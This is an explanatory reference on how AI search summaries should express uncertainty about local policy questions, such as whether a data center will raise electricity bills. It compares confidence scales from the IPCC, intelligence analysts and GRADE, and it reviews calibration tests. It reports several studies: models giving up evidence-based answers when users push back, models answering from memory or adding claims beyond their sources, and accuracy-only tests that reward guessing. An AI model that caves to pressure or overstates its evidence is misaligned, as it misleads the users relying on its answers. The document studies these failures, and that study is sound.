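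The campaign also does not refute the claim it promoted. The monitor of the PJM market had independently calculated that data centers added billions of dollars to capacity costs. OpenAI called the debate legitimate, but the company needs data centers, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. An AI summary that told the resident only that "foreign accounts have spread claims about data centers and bills" would be accurate but would mislead her.

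### The AI companies' own stake

The companies whose systems answer her question all depend on data centers. Google builds its own, OpenAI's models run at sites such as the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents capacity from other firms. Any of them could gain if residents worried less about new projects.

A company's stake in an issue doesn't show that its AI system gives biased answers about it, and neither does a difference between two systems' answers. In November 2026, Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT and Google AI about America's biggest data centers* reported that the two gave strikingly different answers. OpenAI and Google both want data centers, so that shared interest can't explain the difference. The systems may have retrieved different pages. 5W claims that Google's own content appears more often in Google's AI Overviews. That would be more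 relevant to the question of bias, but 5W's estimates can't establish it.

A real test would give each model a fixed set of documents about a large new electricity customer. The customer would be a data center in half of the sets and an aluminum smelter with the same demand and contract in the other half. If a model sounded more reassuring about the data center, the difference could not come from which documents it had retrieved. Giving the same sets to a model whose maker owns no data centers would help separate a company's influence from patterns that all models learn from their training text.

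### The argument for presenting both sides

An AI company might avoid these suspicions by having its system give each side equal space. The argument for doing that runs roughly as follows:

1. The parties to a dispute disagree, and the AI system can't be sure who is right.
2. A system that millions of people use should not push them toward one side.
3. Readers who see both positions can judge for themselves.
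4. So the summary should present both positions equally.

The first premise is often true, and it is the best reason for caution, because models are unreliable judges of evidence. But being unsure who is right doesn't make the two positions equally likely. Someone can doubt that plate readers cut theft by 11% and still be confident that they don't cut it by 90%.

The second premise is most convincing for value questions. Residents should decide whether slightly less car theft justifies a record of everyone's movements, and Mourtgos and Adams leave that choice to communities in their City Journal article. But on a factual question, equal treatment influences readers too, by favoring whichever side has less evidence.

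The third premise fails if readers take equal space as a sign of equal support. Giving two positions equal space would then present them as equally supported even when the evidence favors one, which is called false balance. Few residents can correct for it, since not knowing the evidence is part of why they asked the AI system.

Equal treatment also rewards exaggeration. If a developer says a project will add nothing to bills and its opponents say $20 a month, a reader who splits the difference expects $10. If the opponents say $60 instead, she expects $30, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The developer can lower her estimate in the same way by promising a large saving.

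A better rule is to report the evidence for each factual claim and say who made the claims that have none. This can still produce a two-sided answer, as it should for the EPRI and MIT estimates, because hiding a real conflict between studies to give a clear answer would be as wrong as inventing one.

### Loaded questions about 15-minute cities

A 15-minute city is a planning idea in which shops, schools and other daily needs are a short trip from home. Some people believe it is cover for a global elite's plan to monitor and control residents. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam) describes how Google handled searches on this subject and on "chemtrails", aircraft trails that some people believe are secret weather modification.

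The researchers wrote some neutral queries and some that reflected a belief in the conspiracy, then collected Google's first page of results for a week in January 2026. Of the AI Overviews about 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The article doesn't include the number of overviews behind that percentage, so its precision is hard to judge. Overviews about chemtrails, an older theory that Google had addressed in 2015, rarely mentioned the conspiracy.

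A loaded query such as "15 minute city segregation" could bring a notably different overview from "15-minute cities". Most overviews for loaded queries rejected the conspiracy theory, but often they just called it misinformation without giving reasons. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which first published the article, that the overviews are meant to match web content to "the words in your query". This may be part of the problem, because a resident who has heard only the conspiracy version will search in its terms and get pages that use them.

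One overview described critics' backlash as focused on control. That wording combines the false claim that planners intend to confine people with reasonable objections to cameras or traffic restrictions. A careful answer could reject the false claim, explain what the town's plan would restrict, and leave residents to decide whether the plan is worth it.

### When the user pushes back

People also argue with answers they dislike. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models would stick to the evidence. The models had to choose the confidence label (very high, high, medium or low) that experts had given each of 770 claims in two U.S. National Climate Assessments.

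The researchers tested each model on all 16 combinations of four levels of information and four kinds of user. They gave the model the claim alone, the claim with its supporting evidence, that plus the research gaps, or all of that plus the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user was either neutral or pushed for a wrong label by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing other researchers.

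With the claim alone, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% with a neutral user to 4.3% when the user cited other researchers. More evidence helped it resist, but for some models the research gaps made things worse:

| Accuracy when the user cites other researchers | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
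| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the experts' explanation typically states their confidence in the same standard terms as the labels, which often gave the models the answer. Even so, Llama got only about half right.

Steady scores can also mislead. The smallest Gemma model scored 54.2% on the bare claims both with a neutral user and with one who cited other researchers. But 53.9% of the claims are labeled "high", so a model could score about the same by always choosing that label.

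The pressure was also unusually direct. The prompts ended with a request to rate the claim "accordingly", so a model that gave in was partly following an instruction. The models tested were small open ones with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They were far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to those systems.

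The result about research gaps still matters for local questions, where most of what a summary can report is gaps. After a model states that no study covers the resident's utility, it may be easier to get it to agree that "bills will definitely rise". The experiment suggests that a statement of what is unknown should come with an overall judgment of how strong the evidence is and why. Without that judgment, the user can fill the gap with whatever he already believes.

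### The swap test

A swap test checks whether a model is equally cautious about politically opposite conclusions. The tester reverses the political direction of a result, keeps the evidence the same, and compares how much the model hedges on each version. For example, in an invented study of 60 towns, new bike lanes raised shop sales by 4%, with an interval from 1% to 7%. A second version has the same design and numbers, but sales fell by 4%. In a town where the left wants the lanes and the right doesn't, the first version favors the left and the second favors the right.

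The model summarizes each version many times, since answers vary from run to run. Suppose it adds "may" or "one study suggests" to 70% of 200 summaries of the increase but to only 50% of 200 summaries of the decrease. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 29, so it is unlikely to be chance. The tester would then repeat this on other subjects, because a model could hedge more on good news about bike lanes without leaning right in general.

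A difference isn't always bias, because a study that found a decrease in sales would deserve more doubt if earlier research had mostly found increases. The tester can reduce this problem by inventing the policy as well as the study, or by telling the model to rely only on the documents provided.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, either. A model that wrote "bike lanes raise sales" and "bike lanes hurt sales" with complete confidence would treat both sides equally and overstate both results.

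OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model matched requests from opposite political perspectives and compares how fully it helps with each, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses. OpenAI's test varies the wording of questions on each topic from liberal to conservative and checks the responses for faults such as one-sided coverage or amplifying the user's slant. A language model grades the responses in both tests.

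These tests can detect when a model writes a warm essay for one party and a grudging one for the other. But they focus on national American politics, and they don't check whether a model's hedging matches a fixed set of evidence. An answer that respectfully presented a false claim about 15-minute cities beside its rebuttal could do well on both tests.

Left and right are also a poor guide to many town disputes. For the resident's question, it would be more useful to swap the developer and the project's opponents. In one pack, the developer's consultant estimates that bills will fall by $3 a month. In the other, the opponents' consultant uses the same method and estimates that bills will rise by $3. If the model writes "an analysis found" for one estimate and "critics claim" for the other, it is treating them differently because of who hired the consultants.

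## What a well-hedged answer should say

An AI system could tell the resident that "data centers may raise household electricity bills." This is true and favors neither the developer nor the project's opponents, but she can't act on it. "May" could mean that an increase is possible but not certain, that hardly anyone has studied the question, that bills rise in some towns and not in others, or that only the opponents predict an increase. If the effect varies by town, she should find out about her own utility. If only the opponents predict an increase, she should ask to see their calculations.

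### Four kinds of hedge

A likelihood hedge indicates how likely something is, as in "bills will probably rise" or "there is about a 70% chance". An evidence hedge describes how strong the evidence is, as in "this comes from one small study". A scope hedge limits a claim to certain places, years, outcomes or sizes of project. A source hedge identifies who made the claim and what they stand to gain.

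How likely a claim is, how strong the evidence for it is, and whether that evidence applies locally are separate questions. A weather service with decades of good records may put the chance of rain at 50%, which is a well-supported statement about an uncertain event. Someone who has seen one page of a leaked contract may be 90% sure of a rate increase on very weak evidence. The wrong kind of hedge can also mislead. "One study suggests that data centers add $1.70 per megawatt-hour" casts doubt on a figure that is a reasonable estimate for the 42 utilities in the study. The bigger doubt is whether a resident's own utility resembles those 42, and the sentence doesn't mention them.

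The notice that "AI can make mistakes", which appears in some form beneath many chatbots, serves none of these purposes. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how it wants its models to behave, described ChatGPT's version as a general request to check important facts, "independent of model responses". Because the notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, it gives anyone who already knows that AI systems make errors no evidence about whether a particular answer is right. If three sentences of a four-sentence answer are correct, the notice doesn't help the reader find the wrong one. She can distrust all four, including a correct account of how regulators set rates, or ignore the notice. It may still be useful to someone who has never used a chatbot.

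### Rules for climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, has hundreds of authors who need to mean the same thing by the same words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them two separate scales.

The first scale, confidence, has five steps from very low to very high. Authors choose a step by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is a judgment of a finding's validity, and authors should not treat it as a probability. The second scale, likelihood, does express a probability, and authors use it when they have a quantitative basis, such as a set of model runs or a formal survey of experts.

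Two of the IPCC's rules suit thin evidence well. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report both facts and don't assign a confidence level. They also must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. That would confuse Keynes's two urns, one known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. When the evidence for a finding is overwhelming, they may state it as fact.

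American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The Director of National Intelligence approved it in its present form in January 2015 and again in June 2023, according to the intelligence community's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also attaches percentages to words, but different ones:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
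|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| "About as likely as not" (IPCC) or "roughly even chance" (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An AI summary that uses these words without the numbers leaves readers to guess which scale applies, if either does.

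Analysts may also express confidence in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". The directive doesn't define high or low confidence, which is a weakness. Its other rules are more useful for a short answer. Analysts must put the main message first, describe their sources' possible biases, separate assumptions from information, and list signs that would change the judgment. They must also explain how a new assessment differs from earlier ones. They should not avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

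The World Health Organization and many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies traditionally start at low. The panel then lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that researchers left some results unpublished. It can raise the rating of an observational study, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

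GRADE's developers also recommend verbs to match the ratings. Panels write that a treatment "reduces" deaths if the certainty of the evidence is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low. If it is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain. So "may" has a fixed meaning in a GRADE summary, but not in most AI summaries. Panels also rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation, which depends partly on what patients value.

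### What each would do with three studies and a forecast

Three studies of how data centers affect household electricity costs had different results. The Rutgers study found no statistically significant effect, the MIT study found an increase of 2.1%, and the EPRI study found a decrease of 6%. JLARC also forecast that costs for a typical Virginia household could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040.

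An IPCC author would probably split the question into parts. All three studies are consistent with the statement that data centers didn't cause a large increase in the average household's bill through 2024, so the author could give it medium confidence. The studies disagree about whether the effect was a small increase or a small decrease. When a quantity could go either way, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe the conditions or evidence for each direction, so the author would explain that spare capacity pushes rates down and expensive new plants push them up. The author would rate the forecast separately, without a likelihood term, because JLARC didn't assign probabilities to its four scenarios.

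An intelligence analyst would have to go further, because the customer wants to know about one campus. The analyst might write, "A large increase in this household's bill within two years is unlikely." In a separate sentence, the analyst would state low confidence in the basis for that judgment, because no study covers a campus of this size. The analyst would also mention that EPRI gets much of its funding from utilities and name a sign to watch for, such as an application to regulators for a new gas plant.

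A GRADE panel would traditionally start the three studies at low certainty because none is a randomized trial. For the resident's own bill, it would lower the rating further, to "very uncertain", because the results conflict and most of the data centers studied were much smaller than the campus. The panel would judge the forecast separately from the studies' estimates, by the quality of its model and inputs.

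GRADE is the least helpful of the three for local policy, where randomized trials are rare. A careful comparison of 80 towns and a before-and-after count in one town could both be rated very low certainty, though the comparison deserves much more weight. Newer GRADE guidance partly fixes this by letting observational studies start at high certainty if the panel uses a detailed tool to check for bias, although most are then rated down for bias. ICD 203 has the opposite weakness, because an analyst who must offer a judgment can say "unlikely" on very little evidence, and a reader who remembers only that word will miss the low confidence stated in the next sentence.

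### What current rules ask of AI systems

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

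The October 2025 version had a section on expressing uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, a model was to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behavior. It had to consider how uncertain it was and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By default it was to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages and confidence intervals, though it could give ranges for uncertain quantities. On topics with several viewpoints, it was to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support, which is a sensible rule against false balance.

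OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes in that version from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that these score 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2 points, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. A confident answer then scores 3p − 2 on average, and a hedged one scores 1.2p − 0.5. The model scores best by answering confidently when p is above about 83%, hedging when p is between about 42% and 83%, and giving no answer when p is below about 42%.

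The model can also change what it claims. "The campus will add $4 a month to your bill" is unlikely to be right, so the model could instead say "past data centers mostly changed average bills by a few dollars a month", which is likely to be right. Giving a range or limiting the scope lets a model make a true statement confidently, which is usually better than making a doubtful one and adding "I think". The phrases in the Spec's examples are mostly about likelihood, so a model could use them all without mentioning which towns a study covered.

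Many tests of AI models discourage this kind of hedging. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy-based evaluations reward unwarranted guessing.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and admit when it doesn't know. It also treats vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". On political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. By these standards, an overconfident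 "yes" and an empty "it depends" would both be faults. Like the Model Spec, the constitution describes what a company wants from its models, which may differ from what they do.

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", contains two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order is right to distinguish incomplete from contradictory information, because they call for different hedges. The resident needs to hear both that no study covers her utility and that the EPRI and MIT estimates have opposite signs.

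The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't cover free chatbots that residents use or models that cities buy. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the requirement as in force. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

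At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for test scores on ambiguous questions and the standing instructions for how a model should respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. OMB wants contracts to let an agency end them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

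An article in Lawfare calls these great principles to aim for but argues that enforcing them is not simple, partly because a model's outputs vary from one run to the next. An agency could manage that variation by asking each question 50 times. The larger problem is that the minimum requirements include no test of whether a model's hedges match the evidence, so a vendor could supply every required document for a model that adds "may" to every claim.

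### A proposed specification

None of these rules was written for a four-sentence answer about a town. The following specification is this reference's own proposal for that purpose. An AI summary of an empirical local question should:

1. Give the best estimate first, with a range, in units the reader uses. If the evidence supports no estimate, start with what it does support.
2. Identify the kind of evidence behind the estimate, such as a study with a comparison group, a before-and-after count or someone's judgment.
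3. State the scope of that evidence and the most important way in which the reader's case differs.
4. Mark each forecast as a forecast, with its main assumption, and name interested sources next to their claims.
5. Name the document, event or measurement most likely to change the answer.
6. Leave the value question to the reader.

The estimate comes first because some readers stop after one line, and because a writer who has to start with an estimate can't use qualifications to avoid giving one. This order combines ICD 203's rule about the main message with its rule against avoiding hard judgments. The second and third items draw on the IPCC and GRADE, which both rate the evidence separately from the size of the effect.

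The summary should attach each hedge to the claim it limits and use it once. "Regulators set this utility's rates" needs no hedge. If the summary adds "may" to both that statement and the forecast beside it, the reader can't tell which is doubtful.

The last item often needs no text of its own. The resident asked about her bill, so the answer can end there. If she asks whether she should oppose the campus, the summary can describe the consequences of each choice and how certain each one is. It should not weigh them for her, because the right balance depends on how much she cares about the school budget.

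### Three answers to the resident

She asks, "Will the proposed data center raise my electricity bill?" Her power comes from a shareholder-owned utility, and the project is the 500-megawatt campus. An overconfident answer might read:

> Yes, data centers drive up household electricity bills because they use enormous amounts of power. Families near large facilities already pay up to $37 more a month, and you can expect a similar increase once the campus opens.

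This presents the high end of JLARC's 2040 forecast for Virginia as something that has already happened, and the forecast wasn't about living near a facility. A reassuring answer could be just as bad. For example, "No, research shows that data centers lower household rates by 6%" applies one disputed estimate to a project unlike the ones in the study.

An evasive answer would avoid these errors:

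> Some studies suggest that data centers may raise electricity bills, while others suggest they may lower them. The effect depends on many factors. Supporters point to economic benefits, while critics worry about costs. Your utility may have more information.

Every sentence in the answer is true, but would still be true if "data centers" were changed to "factories", which is a quick way to recognize this kind of writing. The answer includes no numbers, and "contact your utility" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to ask.

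A good answer, at a little over 120 words, might be:

> The data center campus probably won't raise your bill much in the first year or two. After that, the effect depends mostly on who pays for any new power plants and lines, and nobody has measured it for a project this large. Most studies of past data centers put the average effect between a $2 monthly saving and a $4 increase. One study, mostly by researchers at a utility-funded nonprofit, found a saving of about $11. Those data centers were mostly far smaller than this 500-megawatt campus. A forecast for Virginia has data centers adding $14 to $37 a month by 2040, depending on how much gets built. You could learn more from your utility's contract with the developer, especially from what the developer owes if it uses less power than planned.

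This answer is less certain than the first and far more informative than the second. The resident learns how large past effects were, why her case could differ, and which document to request before the council votes. It includes the EPRI estimate even though it is an outlier, because leaving it out would hide the study most favorable to the project. It also names EPRI's funders without suggesting that their interest makes the result wrong.

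Its opening sentence is the easiest to challenge. It relies on evidence that grid costs take years to reach household bills and that state average prices change little at first. Wholesale costs can move faster. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab, the capacity price in much of PJM's territory rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in the previous auction to $269.92 in the 2025/2026 auction. PJM attributed the jump to tighter supply, higher demand, new market rules and companies offering less capacity.

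If the resident lives in PJM's territory, growing demand across the region could raise her bill even if the council rejects the campus. The answer should include this, because she may otherwise blame the next increase on the wrong project or expect a "no" vote to protect her from it.

### Harder cases

Suppose the only evidence is the imagined 80-town study, whose estimate isn't statistically significant. A summary could say, "The only study found bills about $3 a month higher in towns with a data center, but its results also fit anything from a $1 saving to a $7 increase." That is better than reporting that research found no effect. If the interval had instead run from a 30-cent saving to a 40-cent increase, the summary could fairly open with "Little or no change", then add that this comes from a single study. Both results could be called "null", so the summary has to report the interval.

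A company that sells software for adjusting traffic signals advertises that trips became 22% shorter on streets in its customers' cities. If this is the only evidence, the summary could begin, "Trips may get somewhat shorter, but probably by less than the 22% the company advertises." The company chose which streets' results to publish, so the typical result is probably smaller. The summary should also say whether the company published all its results and how it measured them.

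The answer should also say "I found no independent study" rather than "no independent study exists." ChatGPT's candidate pages can change a lot from one run to the next, so an AI system usually has no grounds for the second claim. A measurement on streets that the city picks before the software is installed would help most.

When the only evidence is a forecast, the summary should open by stating that nobody has observed the effect yet. It should then name the forecaster, give the full range and state the most important assumption, because leaving that out can change the probability a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a utility has a 40% chance of building a new plant. Bills have an 80% chance of rising by more than $5 a month if it builds the plant and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. A summary that reports the 80% without the condition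 "if the utility builds a plant" overstates the risk by a factor of more than two.

If nobody has a good estimate of the 40%, the summary shouldn't invent one to get a single number. It can give the two conditional results and point the reader to the utility's long-term plan, which would show whether the utility intends to build.

Suppose existing research estimates that data centers raise bills by $3 a month, with a standard error of $1, and a study published last week estimates that they lower bills by $1, with a standard error of $2. News stories about the new study may fill the search results, and a headline might read "Data centers cut bills, study finds."

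If the two estimates are independent and measure the same effect, the usual way to combine them is to weight each by one divided by its squared standard error. That gives the older research a weight of 1 and the new study a weight of 0.25. The combined estimate is (3 × 1 − 1 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or $2.20 a month, with a 95% interval from about 45 cents to $3.95. So the new study should lower the estimate but not reverse it. The two results may not conflict, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time.

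The summary could report an increase of about $2 a month and mention that a new study lowered the figure from $3. ICD 203 requires this kind of explanation when a judgment changes, and it would help a resident who got a different answer the week before. The formula only accounts for chance, though. If the new study covered the resident's own utility, it would deserve more weight than its standard error implies. If its method differed substantially from the earlier ones, averaging could hide that difference, and the summary should explain it instead.

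### Objections

People reasonably complain that hedges make answers too long. The good answer is more than three times as long as the overconfident one, and Google may have room for only two or three sentences above its search results. A version under 40 words could be: "Probably not by much at first. Studies of smaller data centers mostly found average changes of a few dollars a month either way. For a campus this large, it depends on who pays for new plants and lines." This keeps the estimate, the kind of evidence and the most important limit on scope, which matter most when space is short. The EPRI study, the forecast and the contract can go in a longer version that readers click to see.

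Users seem to dislike caveats. In March 2026 OpenAI updated the GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credit user feedback for the changes. Most answers would be better without a sentence about how complex everything is. But a company that trains on user approval has to make sure the model doesn't also learn to drop limits such as "in 42 utilities", because readers who don't know about a limit won't notice that it's missing.

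A hedged answer can help someone who has to vote on Tuesday if it explains what the outcome depends on, because the council or the state may be able to change that condition. A hedge that only expresses doubt is useless to that voter. The New Jersey State Policy Lab article lists larger upfront payments, deposits and minimum demand commitments among the terms that regulators could require. A resident who is told only "Yes, your bill will go up" would have no reason to ask about the contract. If she learns that her bill depends on what happens if the campus uses less power than planned, she can ask for a minimum payment.

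Some companies probably add hedges to protect themselves from lawsuits, though an outsider can't easily know the motive behind a sentence. But a useful hedge commits the company to a claim that people can check. If an AI summary states that the studies covered mostly small data centers, anyone can look up the studies and show if that is wrong. Nobody can disprove "AI can make mistakes", so that warning protects the company better but is less useful as a hedge. OpenAI's 2025 Spec made a similar distinction in an example where a user asks about buying a stock. It counted a reply as a violation if the model just explained that it isn't a licensed adviser and listed general considerations. The approved reply also declined to give direct advice, but it added that broad index funds serve most people better than single stocks.

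A more serious problem is that a model can follow the specification and still get the facts wrong. It might describe a consultant's estimate as a study, or name a contract term that has no bearing on household rates. A detailed hedge makes an answer look careful, so these errors could be more persuasive than a plain overstatement. In Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment, overstatement fell most when models had both instructions and the full documents, which suggests a partial remedy. The specification supplies only the instructions, so an AI system should also open a study before describing it, because it often can't tell the study's scope from two search extracts.

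## How to measure whether hedging matches the evidence

An AI company could adopt every rule in the previous section and still not know whether its system's answers follow them. Weather forecasters check their forecasts by recording a probability and comparing it with the next day's weather. Forecasts about household electricity bills take much longer to check, so researchers have tried several substitutes for this method.

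### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose an AI system made ten claims about local projects, and people later learned whether each was true. The system gave five claims an 80% chance of being true, and three were. It gave the other five a 40% chance, and two were.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To calculate it, group the claims by stated confidence and weight each group by its size:

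calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b, and N is the total number of claims. The 80% group was right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2, and the 40% group had no gap. Each group contains half the claims, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

The Brier score compares each claim with its own outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

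Here p_i is the stated probability of claim i, and y_i is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is zero. In the 80% group, each true claim adds 0.04 and each false one adds 0.64. In the 40% group, each true claim adds 0.36 and each false one adds 0.16. The average over all ten claims is 0.26.

A second system assigns 50% to every claim. Half of the claims are true, so its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.5², or 0.25. It beats the first system on both measures without distinguishing likely claims from unlikely ones. The first system's answers are more informative, and its fault is easy to fix. If it had used 60% instead of 80%, its calibration error would also be zero and its Brier score would be 0.24.

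A model can distinguish true claims from false ones and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 would rate a random true hypothesis above a random false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Both still scored about the same as a model that answered 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

### Why these scores don't settle local questions

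Both formulas require knowing what was true. Even five years after the campus opens, its effect on the resident's bill will only be an estimate from a comparison group, with an interval around it. A claim such as "the campus adds less than $5 a month" might never be settled.

Checking calibration also takes many claims. If a perfectly calibrated system makes 20 claims at 70% confidence, the share that are true could easily fall anywhere from 50% to 90% by chance. Narrowing that margin to 5 percentage points either way takes more than 300 independent claims. Electricity bills in 20 towns that buy from the same wholesale market tend to rise and fall together, so claims about them provide far fewer than 20 independent tests.

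A model can be well calibrated on average while ignoring the evidence, as the system that always answers 50% shows. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) prove that a model's squared error has two parts. The first is the error in its average confidence on each question, and the second comes from its confidence not changing correctly with the evidence for the same question. Good calibration does not limit the second part.

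Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time from a weak set of documents and 90% of the time from a strong set. If it is always 50% confident, it is perfectly calibrated across the two sets, because it is right half the time. But its confidence is 40 percentage points too high with the weak documents and 40 points too low with the strong ones.

### False certainty and false uncertainty

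False certainty is claiming more than the evidence supports, and false uncertainty is claiming less. Both depend on the evidence available when the model wrote the answer, so they can be measured before the campus opens. If that evidence was thin, a summary that flatly states bills will not rise is falsely certain, even if bills later stay the same.

One answer can hedge too much on one claim and too little on another. "Regulators may have a role in setting rates, and the campus will add $4 to your bill" hedges a well-established fact and states a guess as certain.

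Counting hedge words detects neither fault reliably. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an automated audit of how models discuss disputed topics such as seed oils and the causes of historical collapses. The audit counts hedging markers and looks for topics where more than 33% of a model's responses have none. The evasive answer about bills would count as hedged, because one "may" is enough. "In the 42 utilities studied, prices rose by $1.70 per megawatt-hour" might count as unhedged, although it states its limits exactly.

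Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes 2025 research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious. If that holds for local questions, a resident who sounds worried about her bill may be less likely to get an explanation of the probabilities.

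### Changing the evidence to see whether confidence follows

An evidence pack is a fixed set of documents that a tester gives to a model. If the tester removes the only study from the pack, a well-calibrated model should give a less confident answer. The tester doesn't need to know the policy's true effect to check this.

Peters and colleagues used this method in Polistemics. They took party positions from the official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch national elections. Each of the 485 items has a party, a policy statement, the party's stance and its stated reasons. A language model rewrote the reasons as passages of four to six sentences that opened by clearly stating the stance.

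The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash for each party's position under six conditions. The table gives the average German scores.

| Condition | What the model received | What it should have done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A passage that states the position clearly | State the position without hedging | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | The same | Within 1 point of baseline |
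| Counterfactual | The opposite position, taken from an ideologically distant party | Report the position in the passage | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No passage | Say that the evidence is missing | 86% |
| Vague | A passage rewritten to hide the stance | Say that the text doesn't settle the question | 85% |
| Contradictory | The original passage and one that conflicts with it | Report both and say that they conflict | 80% |

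For the vague condition, a model rewrote each passage to sound decisive without taking a side. The German Christian Democrats' original passage supported sending weapons to Ukraine. The vague version calls peace in Europe a top strategic priority but doesn't say whether the party would send weapons.

Three smaller models judged every answer by yes-or-no questions, and the majority decided. For calibration, they checked whether the answer took a definite stance, expressed doubt, stated the limits of the documents, or used outside knowledge. At baseline, a definite stance passed and a hedge failed, but this scoring was reversed in the vague and contradictory conditions. A model that hedged every answer would therefore do well with vague evidence but fail two of the three calibration questions at baseline.

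When the evidence was absent, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer and got a perfect score. Claude and Qwen scored 83% and 74%, respectively, because they usually admitted that the evidence was missing but then answered from memory. Those answers matched the party's actual position 93% and 79% of the time. A voter might welcome such an answer with a warning, so the scoring is arguably harsh. Answering from memory is riskier for the resident, because the campus hasn't been built yet and no model can have learned how it affects bills.

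With vague passages, only 61% of answers said the text left the position unclear, and 24% added claims that weren't in it. With contradictory passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever came first. If models do the same with studies, the order of the search results could determine whether the resident hears about the MIT estimate or the EPRI one. But this preference didn't appear in the Dutch data, where the models and conditions otherwise ranked the same and scores were higher.

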